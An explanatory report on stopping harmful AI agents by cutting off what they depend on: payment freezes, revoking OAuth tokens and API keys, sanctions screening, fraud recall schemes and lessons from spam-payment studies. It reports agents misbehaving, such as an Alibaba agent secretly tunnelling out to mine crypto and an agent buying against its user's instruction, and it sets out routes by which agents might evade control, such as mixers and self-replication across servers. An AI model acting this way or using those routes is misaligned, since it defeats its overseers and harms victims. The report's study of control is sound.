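# Freezing payments and revoking credentials to stop harmful AI agents

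## What an AI agent needs in order to act, and who can withdraw it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools and accounts with little human involvement. It might order stock for a shop, answer a company's email or trade on an exchange. Almost everything it does passes through other companies' systems. A cloud company runs its software, an email provider carries its messages, and a bank or card network moves its money. Any of these firms can stop serving it. Freezing a harmful agent's payments or revoking its credentials (the data that services accept as proof of identity or permission) could therefore stop it. Both measures are narrower than switching off the underlying AI model, which may serve millions of other people.

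Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent has direct access to tools, so it can take actions that a chatbot can only describe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies, lists code, file systems, browsers and outside services among these tools. Agents vary in how autonomous they are. Some propose each step and wait for approval, while others run continuously and a human can at most override them.

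An AI agent works in a loop. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for its accounts, sets a goal. A program sends the goal to a model, and the model returns a next step, such as asking a supplier for a price. The program carries out the step with one of its tools, sends the result back to the model and gets another step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop, with the agent fetching tools and data for the model many times in one task. The credentials are normally stored in the program rather than in the model. A declined payment does not end the loop, because the refusal goes back to the model as another result and the model can then return a different step.

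Millions of people gave agents this kind of access in the autumn of 2026. Meta released a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to the company's earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. In December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

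### Six dependencies and their controllers

| What the agent needs | Who controls it | What withdrawal means |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The developer or hosting company; for a downloadable model, whoever has a copy | The provider refuses further requests; nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Computing power | A cloud company, or the owner of the machine | The company shuts down the machine or closes the customer's account |
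| Service accounts | Email providers, shops, code hosts, marketplaces | The service locks or closes the account |
| Credentials | The service that issues them, and the account holder | The service stops accepting them |
| Money | Banks, card networks, payment firms, stablecoin issuers; for other crypto-assets, whoever has the key | The firm declines payments or blocks the balance |
| An identity that others accept | The operator, identity providers, and each service that decides whom to trust | The provider marks the identity invalid, and services that check it refuse the agent |

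Withdrawing a model can affect many more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 returned worldwide only on 1 July. Any agent that ran on Fable 5, however harmless, had to switch models or stop. An agent running on a downloaded model on its operator's own machine would have kept working.

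An account is a standing relationship with a service, and a credential is what a program presents to use that account. A service that closes an account normally shuts out every program that relied on it, whereas cancelling one credential leaves the account open to programs that use other credentials.

Identity is the least developed of the six, because most agents borrow their operator's. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the shopper's account. The retailer may recognise the company that provides the agent but be unable to tell which agent placed the order. To shut that agent out, it may have to block the customer or everything the provider sends. Stopping only that agent requires attribution, which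 means establishing which agent and which operator are behind an account, credential or action.

A chokepoint is a firm that many actions must pass through and that can refuse them. Denton applies the word to financial firms in particular in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, but cloud companies and email providers also fit the definition. None of these firms controls the whole agent, and Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

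### Passwords, API keys and OAuth tokens

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the password. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, major US banks were finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts in October 2026, in many cases because the customers had given the agent their username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that sharing a password gives the outside program far broader access than it needs, and that the customer cannot limit how long that access lasts. To cut the program off, the customer must change the password, which cuts off every other program that uses it.

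An API key is a long-lived secret string that lets a program use a service through its application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs make requests of each other. An agent's software typically attaches a key to each request it sends to a model provider, and the provider bills the key's account. Anyone who copies the key can usually use it.

OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a user's account within set limits and without the user's password. Booth and colleagues note that it is the main method of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. Suppose an agent needs to read a company's mailbox:

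1. The agent's software sends the user to the email provider's authorisation server, the machine that issues permissions.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request, so the password never reaches the agent.
3. The server gives the software an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope (reading mail, say, but not deleting it) and a specific lifetime.
4. The software presents the access token to the mail server, which checks it and hands over the messages.
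5. When the access token expires, the software can send the authorisation server a second string, the refresh token, and receive a new access token in return.

An OAuth grant consists of the user's approval and the tokens issued under it. A refresh token is optional, but an agent that works for weeks will usually need one. If the provider cancels only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another, so the provider must cancel both.

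A grant can also outlast the purpose the user gave it for. In Luitel's example, the shopper may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier. The token is still valid at checkout, and the shop cannot see today's instruction not to buy.

### Bank accounts, cards and crypto wallets

A bank account is a record of what a bank owes its customer. Money leaves the account only when the bank changes that record, so the bank has a chance to refuse. A card is a credential that lets a merchant draw on an account or a line of credit through a card network, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines each purchase. A payment token is a limited substitute for a card or account that lets an agent spend without needing the full card number. Several companies are now writing standards for these tokens.

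Every bank account belongs to a person or company whose identity the bank has checked. An AI agent has no such identity of its own, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, so an agent without a human sponsor would have to rely on crypto-assets.

Crypto-assets are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each holding belongs to an address, a public label roughly like an account number. A private key is the secret number that authorises transfers from that address, so anyone who has the key can move the funds. A crypto wallet is the software or device that stores the key. No bank can reset a lost key or decline a transfer because the customer's identity looks wrong.

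Stablecoins, which are crypto-assets pegged to a currency such as the dollar, are a partial exception. The issuer is usually a company that can block particular addresses. Whoever holds the key to a blocked address can still sign a transfer, but the coins will not move. The issuer can therefore stop payments in a system whose designers meant to avoid that kind of control.

Product names use the word "wallet" loosely. ChatGPT's Wallet, for example, is a feature with which users approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, uses "digital wallet" for blockchain wallets, accounts in which a company holds the customer's balance, and delegated payment credentials. A single company can decide to cancel a delegated credential, but nobody can cancel the private key that controls a blockchain wallet.

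### Freezing, revoking, suspending and seizing

A freeze is an order or technical act that stops funds from moving without changing who owns them. A bank can freeze an account, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze an address. A freeze stops only the funds that are still in the account or at the address when it takes effect. Leakage is the share of funds or access that escapes before then. If an agent holds $5,000 and moves $1,000 before the freeze takes effect, the leakage is one fifth.

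Revocation makes a credential invalid before it would have expired. It affects only future requests and doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails. It is normally final for that credential, so an operator who wants to restore access has to issue a new one. Suspension reversibly withdraws an agent's identity or account, so it suits cases where nobody yet knows whether the agent has done anything wrong.

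A seizure goes further than any of these, because an authority takes control of the asset itself, usually under a court order. Police may seize a server, a web domain or the contents of a bank account, and a court may later transfer ownership permanently. To seize crypto-assets, the authority needs the private key or help from someone who can move the funds.

Perez groups the technical means of stopping an AI system by how drastic they are. Hard stops revoke the system's identity and authorisations, soft stops sharply restrict its permissions or its access to tools, and another group acts on the computing hardware.

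### Three reference cases

Case A is a business agent that works under its operator's accounts. A small importer uses it to reorder stock and correspond with suppliers, and it holds five things:

- a payment token, linked to the company's card, for buying from online suppliers;
- an API key for the hosted model that does its planning;
- an API key for the cloud service on which its software runs;
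- an OAuth grant to the company's orders mailbox, with an access token and a refresh token;
- a crypto wallet with $5,000 in a stablecoin, for suppliers abroad.

The card issuer, model provider, cloud company, email provider and stablecoin issuer are outside firms that can each take away one item the agent needs. The importer can cancel the first four through its own accounts, and if it kept a copy of the private key, it can move the stablecoins somewhere safe. Qu and colleagues put agents like this, whose sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, at the lowest of four levels of independence. They consider such agents trivial to stop, because shutting down the process or revoking its credentials halts the agent. This is true only if the importer knows everything the agent holds. An agent may pass some of its permissions to sub-agents that it sets to work. This creates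 a delegation chain, the sequence of permissions from a person to an agent and on to its sub-agents, which can be longer than the operator realises.

In Case B, a criminal runs the agent through rented or stolen accounts. The criminal might rent a server under a false name, use an API key copied from a careless company and collect the proceeds in the bank account of someone paid to lend it. The agent could send phishing messages or mass spam, and Qu and colleagues note that people already use language models for both. The agent may be technically identical to the one in Case A, and the same kinds of firm can refuse to serve it. But this operator will not cooperate and will replace whatever the firms withdraw. The accounts are in other people's names, and some of those people are victims, so even a correct revocation can harm an innocent person.

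Case C is an agent that holds its own wallet keys and has no human in control. Parts of this setup already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, describes how an agent can generate keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, so that not even the person who deployed it can extract them. Spore.fun, which began in 2024, runs agents on such hardware with their own wallets and social-media accounts. The agents issue crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep, and they also create successor agents. Usually a human still keeps the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the profit. An agent falls under Case C if that person dies, abandons it or never kept any means of control.

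Such an agent has to earn enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write this condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends on model use, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sustaining agent yet existed, partly because it was hard for agents to earn enough. Their evidence included the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects in which the best agent had succeeded on 2.5% of them. That result dates from 2025, before Muse or Dots came out, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. An agent can also complete a project without making a profit on it, and Qu and colleagues complain that no thorough benchmark measures revenue and cost together.

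The agent in Case C holds the keys but still has the other five dependencies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, because operators can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on even if it can pay without human approval. Qu and colleagues accept this for an agent that pays its own bills but runs on a single host, since shutting down that instance can disable it whatever its balance. They say such an agent can avoid this only by buying more servers and starting copies of itself faster than anyone can take them down.

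## The argument that chokepoints can stop an agent

The case for stopping an agent by cutting off what it depends on rests on five premises:

1. **Need:** the agent cannot go on doing harm without a certain resource, such as money, a model or an account.
2. **Concentration:** the resource reaches the agent through only a few intermediaries.
3. **Identification:** those intermediaries can tell which account or request is the agent's.
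4. **Speed:** they can act before the agent has done most of the harm.
5. **Scarcity:** substitutes for the resource are rare, slow to get or expensive.

Withdrawing the resource stops an agent if all five premises are true of it, but the agent may carry on if any one is false. The weak premise differs from case to case. The importer in Case A can easily identify its agent. The criminal in Case B can soon get more accounts and servers, so the scarcity premise is doubtful. In Case C, no company controls the wallet key, which undermines the concentration premise for money but not for computing power.

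| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Need | Whether agents, and the work they have delegated, continue after a refusal |
| Concentration | How few banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers and cloud companies handle most of the traffic |
| Identification | Agent registries, and methods of linking accounts and credentials to one agent |
| Speed | How long firms and courts have taken to freeze funds, cancel tokens and seize servers |
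| Scarcity | How quickly operators have replaced lost accounts, domains and servers |

### Denton's case for financial controls

Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England but was speaking in a personal capacity, applied the argument to money in September 2025. Denton starts from an older idea that governments can use computer chips to control the training of powerful models, because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies supply them. Denton thinks payments have much the same properties and give governments a way to control a model after its developer has released it. An agent with money can hire people, advertise, or buy computing power to copy itself. Withdrawing its access to Visa, the payment company Stripe, or SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, could therefore act as a kill switch.

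Denton suggests a two-tier financial system that leaves people's own payments alone and puts special rules on agents:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the APIs through which agents reach financial services;
- limits on what an agent's wallet may buy, or on the volume or value of its payments;
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them;
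- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

These proposals support different premises. Registration helps with identification, and prepared powers save time in an emergency. Value caps limit the loss even if nobody reacts. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first, and a $20 cap would have blocked that order. The whole approach is called "reversible unhobbling". "Unhobbling" is the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's term for making a trained model more capable in other ways, such as giving it tools, and Denton wants regulators to be able to take those tools back.

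The boldest claim in Denton's post is that an AI system without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. Denton gives little evidence for this, and an agent can do plenty of harm without spending money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) recounts how researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network tunnels to mine crypto-assets without being told to. The agent presumably used computing power that its developers were already supplying, so a bank could not have stopped it by declining a payment.

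Denton accepts that agents could use crypto wallets under pseudonyms, but argues that most economic activity, including procurement and hiring, still runs through regulated finance, so an agent must eventually exchange its crypto-assets for ordinary money at an exchange or similar business. Denton also argues that networks tend to become concentrated regardless of what their designers intended, so exchanges and stablecoin issuers are likely to become chokepoints themselves.

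Marino and Juels are more pessimistic. They agree that exchanges and stablecoin issuers offer some control, but an agent can pick an exchange in a country with no regulation, or use a mixer, which hides where crypto-assets came from. It can also pay suppliers directly in stablecoins without using an exchange. Qu and colleagues name some suppliers that make this practical, such as OpenRouter, which sells access to language models for cryptocurrency. Denton's reply therefore works better for an agent that must buy from ordinary businesses than for one that spends only on models and servers. But OpenRouter is also a company and can refuse a customer, which would make the supplier the chokepoint instead of the payment.

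### Panopticons and chokepoints

Denton takes the idea of concentration from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a study of how states use global networks to coerce each other. Farrell and Newman argue that networks develop hubs even without a central planner, because newcomers join where most others already are. SWIFT, for example, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

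A state with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and limit or penalise other parties' use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. The United States and its allies met both conditions in financial messaging, so they could watch payments and exclude banks. On the internet, the United States could collect vast amounts of data from American companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut others off.

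The same gap can appear with agents. A cloud company may be able to see suspicious traffic but lack a procedure or the legal power to disconnect the customer. A payment firm may be able to refuse any payment but unable to tell which ones come from agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, modeled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. A firm would establish who operates the agent and is legally responsible for it, what the agent can do, which accounts and spending limits it has, what evidence links its actions to someone's instructions, and who can pause it.

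Farrell and Newman also describe limits to this power. Oil markets have too many buyers and sellers for any single point of control, and states that fear exclusion start to build alternatives. After Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Russia reportedly took an interest in a blockchain-based payment system. States need years to build such systems, while an agent's operator only has to choose another service that already exists.

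### Three meanings of "stop"

Stopping an agent can mean that its program no longer runs, that it can no longer affect anyone else, or that it can no longer pay to continue. One can happen without the others. If a bank freezes an agent's account after the operator has paid for a server until the end of the month, the program keeps running and can keep sending email. A self-funding agent that loses its income can likewise run until it uses up its reserves and prepaid services.

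Shutting down the program can also leave effects behind. The trade publication A-Team Insight points out that cutting computing power may stop a model's next response while actions already under way continue. In a scenario from Marino and Juels, an agent told to increase its crypto holdings sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that usually nobody can alter or delete. The contract would keep taking victims' money after the agent was shut down.

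| Tool | Program no longer runs | Can no longer affect others | Can no longer pay to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing funds | Only if unpaid suppliers cut it off | Stops harm that requires the frozen money | Yes, unless it has other funds |
| Revoking an email or shop credential | No | Only at that service | Only if it earned or paid through that service |
| Revoking a model API key | The program runs but gets no new steps, unless it has another model | Blocks newly planned actions, but not queued ones | No |
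| Closing a cloud account or seizing a server | Yes, unless a copy runs elsewhere | Stops new actions from that machine | No, if someone else has the wallet key |
| Suspending the agent's identity | No | Only at services that check the identity | Only if payment firms check it |

For most victims, the middle meaning matters most. Someone whose savings an agent is draining needs the transfers to stop, and the program can keep running harmlessly after that. The other two meanings matter more when the agent can find new victims or accounts.

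### Delays and spare routes

A simple formula gives the harm an agent does before anyone stops it:

harm before the stop = harm rate × (detection + attribution + decision + execution + propagation)

Detection is the time until someone notices the harm, and attribution is the time needed to link it to an account or credential. Decision is the time until someone with authority orders a stop. Execution is the time the firm takes to make the change, and propagation is the time until every system applies it.

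Suppose the agent in Case B steals $2,000 an hour. If detection takes six hours, attribution three, decision two, and execution and propagation half an hour each, the agent steals $24,000 over the 12 hours before it is stopped. Making execution instantaneous would save only $1,000, whereas halving the detection time would save $6,000.

The formula assumes a constant harm rate and steps that happen one after another. An agent that copies itself will do harm at a growing rate. Some losses also happen in a single action. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in crypto-assets but sent tokens worth $450,000. Only a limit set beforehand could have prevented that loss.

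The other formula deals with substitutes. If an agent has k independent routes to a resource, any one of which is enough, and each is cut with probability p, then:

probability that all routes are cut = p^k

If the firms have a 90% chance of cutting each of five routes, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of cutting all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The agent would keep at least one working route about 41% of the time. To cut all five with 90% probability, the firms would need a success rate of about 98% on each.

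Independence means that success or failure on one route does not change the odds on the others, which is often false. If all five payment routes depend on one bank, a single decision can close them together, and the probability of closing all five rises towards 0.9. If success on one route tends to go with failure on another, that probability can fall as low as 0.5. An operator who sees the first account close and moves the rest of the money also lowers p.

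If the agent instead needs five different resources and has only one route to each, cutting any one route is enough to stop it. If each attempt again has an independent 90% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. A defender therefore does best to look for the resource with the fewest spare routes.

### How payment controls worked against spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a chokepoint in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam received between August and October 2010 and followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The shops belonged to 45 affiliate programs, organisations that ran the shops and took the payments while independent spammers brought in customers. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received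 card authorisation and 56 settled.

Just 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases for the sellers. Three of these banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. That figure assumes that each program used the same bank for all its shops, which nearly all repeat purchases supported. Web hosts were far more plentiful than banks, and a domain name could cost less than a dollar, but a new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. Four months later, many programs had changed banks, but almost all had moved within the same small group.

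The researchers proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain transactions with blacklisted banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting this to end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not sell goods directly.

Brand owners soon tried a narrower version. They made test purchases to identify a shop's merchant account, then complained to the card network, which pressed the seller's bank to close it. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results over two years, with 676 attempted orders from 40 programs. The 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. In all but a handful of the about 170 complaints for which the researchers had data, the account dropped out of use within 30 days.

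| What followed when an account went out of use | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next sale through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Next sale through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| No further successful purchase | 21% | 18% |

A complaint made sellers much more likely to change banks but barely more likely to stop selling. For medicines, the share of sellers with no further purchases was lower after complaints, at 13% against 18%. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

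Pirated software was different because Microsoft pursued the whole trade and complained about each new account. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reported in slides that 90% of the software programs had folded and that new ones closed quickly. The complaints may not fully explain the closures, because a Latvian bank that several of these sellers used was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis in the same month.

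The surviving sellers adapted. Some demanded photo ID or a prescription to screen out test buyers, though one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others dropped the products of the company that had complained, or disguised the type of goods in card records. The share of medicine sales with a false category rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller ran payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin failed, according to McCoy and colleagues. McCoy (2016) reported that rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Test purchases remained in use. IACC (2023), an anti-counterfeiting industry body's account of its own programme, describes them along with a shared database of terminated merchants.

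These studies are good evidence for concentration and scarcity where a business must take card payments from the public. They are much less encouraging about speed. A 30-day wait was tolerable against a shop selling fake watches, but the agent stealing $2,000 an hour would take $1.44 million in that time. The agent's accounts would also be harder to identify, because investigators found the spam sellers' accounts by buying from them, and they can't buy from an agent that sells nothing.

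## Freezing bank accounts and card payments: speed and leakage

A complaint about a spam seller's merchant account could take up to a month to work. Banks can stop money much faster, sometimes within seconds, but the delay depends on who asks and how much evidence the bank needs. Sanctions have the widest reach, since one decision binds every bank in a country, but they take the most preparation.

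### A sanctions freeze, step by step

Financial sanctions forbid anyone in a country to deal with a listed person's property. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), an audit of 81 OFAC decisions, describes most of the process:

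1. OFAC staff propose a target, consult senior officials and rate the likely effects of sanctions as low, moderate or high.
2. An investigator gathers the evidence into a memorandum, which must give "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria.
3. OFAC's managers and lawyers review the memorandum, and the Justice and State Departments usually do so after them.
4. OFAC's director signs a blocking memorandum. In some cases the Treasury Secretary gives the final approval.
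5. OFAC publishes the name in its list of Specially Designated Nationals.
6. Banks load the new list into their screening software and compare it with their customers and payments.
7. A bank that finds a match blocks the property and reports it to OFAC, normally within ten business days.

OFAC calls freezing "blocking". The steps before publication are private, and how long they take varies by case. Of the 81 decisions, 44 led to a designation, 25 ended without one, and 12 reconsidered names already on the list. OFAC's managers told the auditors that officials short of time may have approved some files orally or by email.

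US law also lets the Treasury freeze assets before it has completed its case against their owner. The State Department gives Congress seven days' notice before it designates a foreign terrorist organisation, and the Treasury may block the group's assets during that time, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Terrorism Designations Primer*. In *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner*, a charity challenged a block that OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had imposed while its finding against the charity was still provisional.

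In the UK, the Foreign Office makes most designations and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) carries out the financial part. OFSI's director, Giles Thomson, told a UK Parliament committee that the office tries to find out before an announcement what the targets own in Britain. More than 1,200 Russia-related designations followed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. OFSI's *Annual Review* (2022) records that the office listed each one the same day and sent an alert to 30,000 email subscribers. Firms must then report any frozen assets "as soon as practicable", according to the UK government's *UK sanctions freeze £25bn of Russian assets* (2025). In the European Union, member governments jointly agree on listings, which normally take effect when the EU's Official Journal publishes them.

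Publication takes a day at most, but the money stays movable until each bank acts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment firms, has assessed more than 150 firms since 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) gives these times:

| Step at the firm | How quickly firms did it |
|---|---|
| Load an updated sanctions list | About two-thirds within one day of notification |
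| Compare the list with customers' names | 76% daily |
| Screen payments | 73% at least daily; nearly six in ten firms that screen payments do it in real time |
| Resolve an alert about a customer's name | 44% within one working day on average; over a quarter in three to five days |
| Resolve an alert about a payment | 47% within one working day on average; about a fifth in three to five days |

A firm that loads the list after one day, screens its customers a day later and takes five days to investigate the alert leaves the account open for a week, unless it restricts the account during the investigation. The FCA found that some firms did not impose such restrictions. OFSI reported that Vanquis Bank left a listed person's account open for eight days, during which the customer withdrew money and made a purchase.

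Screening software also makes mistakes. In the FCA's tests, 90% of alerts identified the right sanctioned party when the names matched exactly, and 75% did when the spelling differed slightly. Some systems ignored one-word names or names containing digits.

A freeze can fail even after the bank has found the right customer. At one bank, staff put a marker on the account but did not cancel the products attached to it, so a debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through. Another bank returned a payment to a newly sanctioned sender when it should have kept the money frozen. An agent's operator may have a card, a savings account and a pending refund at the same bank, and staff have to stop each of them.

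### Refusing a card and recalling a transfer

A card issuer can refuse a purchase within seconds because the shop's bank normally has to request its approval through the card network before the sale goes through. The shop usually receives the money a day or more later, and the networks' rules let the issuer reverse some purchases afterwards.

Cancelling a card may not end subscriptions, because card networks offer services that pass a replacement card's details to merchants that stored the old one. An agent that rents a server by the month could keep it this way, unless the issuer blocks that merchant or closes the account without replacing the card.

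An instant bank transfer leaves much less time. Under EU rules, the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. To get it back, the sender's bank has to ask the recipient's bank, which can return only what is still in the account and usually needs the account holder's consent or a legal ground. Ten seconds is also too short to investigate a possible match with a name on a sanctions list. The EU's 2024 regulation on instant payments therefore requires banks to check their own customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after a new listing, instead of screening every instant transfer.

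The best time to stop a transfer is before it leaves the bank. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But the bank first has to notice something odd, which is difficult when an agent logs in with the customer's password and pays for the kinds of things the customer normally buys.

### Orders that need no sanctions list

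Authorities can also freeze money without putting anyone on a public list. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, revised its Recommendation 4 in 2023 to say that countries should be able to suspend a suspicious transaction, or withhold consent to it, at short notice. Many countries give this power to their financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity.

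EU Directive 2024/1260 requires member states to let their asset recovery offices, which trace criminals' property, take immediate, temporary action when property is about to disappear. This covers the time before a court or prosecutor can issue a formal freezing order. Member states had until 23 November 2026 to put the directive into national law.

In Britain, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can report this to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to go ahead with the transaction. The agency has seven working days to answer, and a refusal normally holds the money for another 31 days. Investigators who need longer can ask a magistrates' court for an account freezing order, which can last up to two years. They must show reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or that someone intends to use it for crime, but they do not have to charge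 anybody.

These powers are better suited than sanctions to stopping a harmful agent because they apply to a particular account or transaction. A bank or police force can use them before it knows whether a person or a program is sending the payments.

### How much the recall schemes catch

In fraud cases, the victim usually makes the first request to stop the money. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which dates from 2018, runs the Financial Fraud Kill Chain process. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint online. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team checks the complaint against its criteria, sends the details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved and the team knows where it went, the team also asks the next bank for a freeze.

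Freezing money sent abroad involves more hand-offs. According to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, the team passes the complaint to an FBI office in the relevant country and to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit. FinCEN then contacts its foreign counterpart, and authorities in that country decide under their own law whether to stop the payment.

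The latest results come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026):

| Scheme and period | Reported losses | Frozen | Share frozen | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, transfers within the US, 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | 39% |
| FBI, transfers abroad, 2025 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | 48% |
| FinCEN, transfers abroad, fiscal year 2025 | $363 million | $182 million | 50% | 50% |

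The two rows for transfers abroad overlap because the FBI refers its cases to FinCEN. A freeze does not guarantee that victims get their money back. FinCEN's partners had returned $95.5 million by the end of the year, about 26% of what victims had reported losing.

Leakage across all fraud must be much higher, since the schemes accept only some cases. *The Financial Fraud Kill Chain*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, gives a minimum of $50,000 for an international transfer and a time limit of 72 hours. In 2025 the FBI's team pursued a total of $1.16 billion in attempted theft. Victims reported losing over $2.9 billion that year to just two kinds of call-centre fraud, fake technical support and impersonation of government officials.

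Speed matters because thieves move the money on. FinCEN (2026) advises that it is most likely to recover a transfer that the victim reports to law enforcement within 72 hours. This is a rule of thumb, since the amount left to recover depends on how fast the thief moves the money. In a simple model where the thief moves half of the remaining money every h hours, the share left in the account after t hours is 2^(−t/h). If h is 24, one eighth is left after 72 hours, but if h is 1, less than 2% is left after six hours.

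Some thieves move money much more slowly. In August 2025, home buyers sent over $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. Their bank couldn't recover it and their attorneys made no progress with the recipient's bank, but when the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account. In Singapore, a commodity firm received an email from a fake supplier on 15 July 2024 and went to the police on 23 July. The authorities still recovered more than $40 million (INTERPOL, *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*). A program that forwards each payment as it arrives would not leave millions in an account for days.

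The FBI team now freezes a smaller share of reported losses. It froze nearly 82% in 2020, according to the FBI's *2020 IC3 Report*. For domestic transfers, FBI figures show a rate of 71% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. A change in the type of fraud may partly explain the fall. Most of the team's cases used to involve a business deceived by email into sending a payment. In 2025 it handled more account takeovers, in which a thief gets into the victim's bank account and may make 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks.

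Splitting the money does not by itself lower the share that banks freeze. If each of 50 equal transfers has a 60% chance of being frozen, the expected share is still 60%. But the team must contact more banks, and the thief has more time before the later requests arrive. An agent could set up such transfers with little effort, although it would still need the 50 accounts.

INTERPOL, which connects national police forces, launched its own stop-payment channel, I-GRIP, in 2022. Police in one country use it to ask police in another to block a payment. In 2023, INTERPOL reported that countries had intercepted more than $200 million since the launch. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* describes Operation First Light 2026, in which police also used I-GRIP. The $293 million includes money from other account freezes and raids, so we can't use it to calculate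 I-GRIP's success rate.

### What escaped the freezes on Russia

The sanctions on Russia after February 2022 are the largest test of what escapes a freeze on named people. By January 2025 the United States had listed more than 6,000 people and organisations under its Russia programmes, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The United States and its allies had blocked more than $58 billion by March 2023. In the UK, firms had reported £28.7 billion of frozen Russia-linked assets to OFSI by May 2025.

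These sums do not give a leakage rate, because there is no reliable total for what the listed people owned. Russia's central bank is an exception, since it published the size of its reserves. In March 2022 the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said Russia could no longer use about $300 billion of its $640 billion, so just over half remained usable. Much of that was gold or Chinese currency, which Western banks did not control, and Russia had been moving its reserves out of dollars for years.

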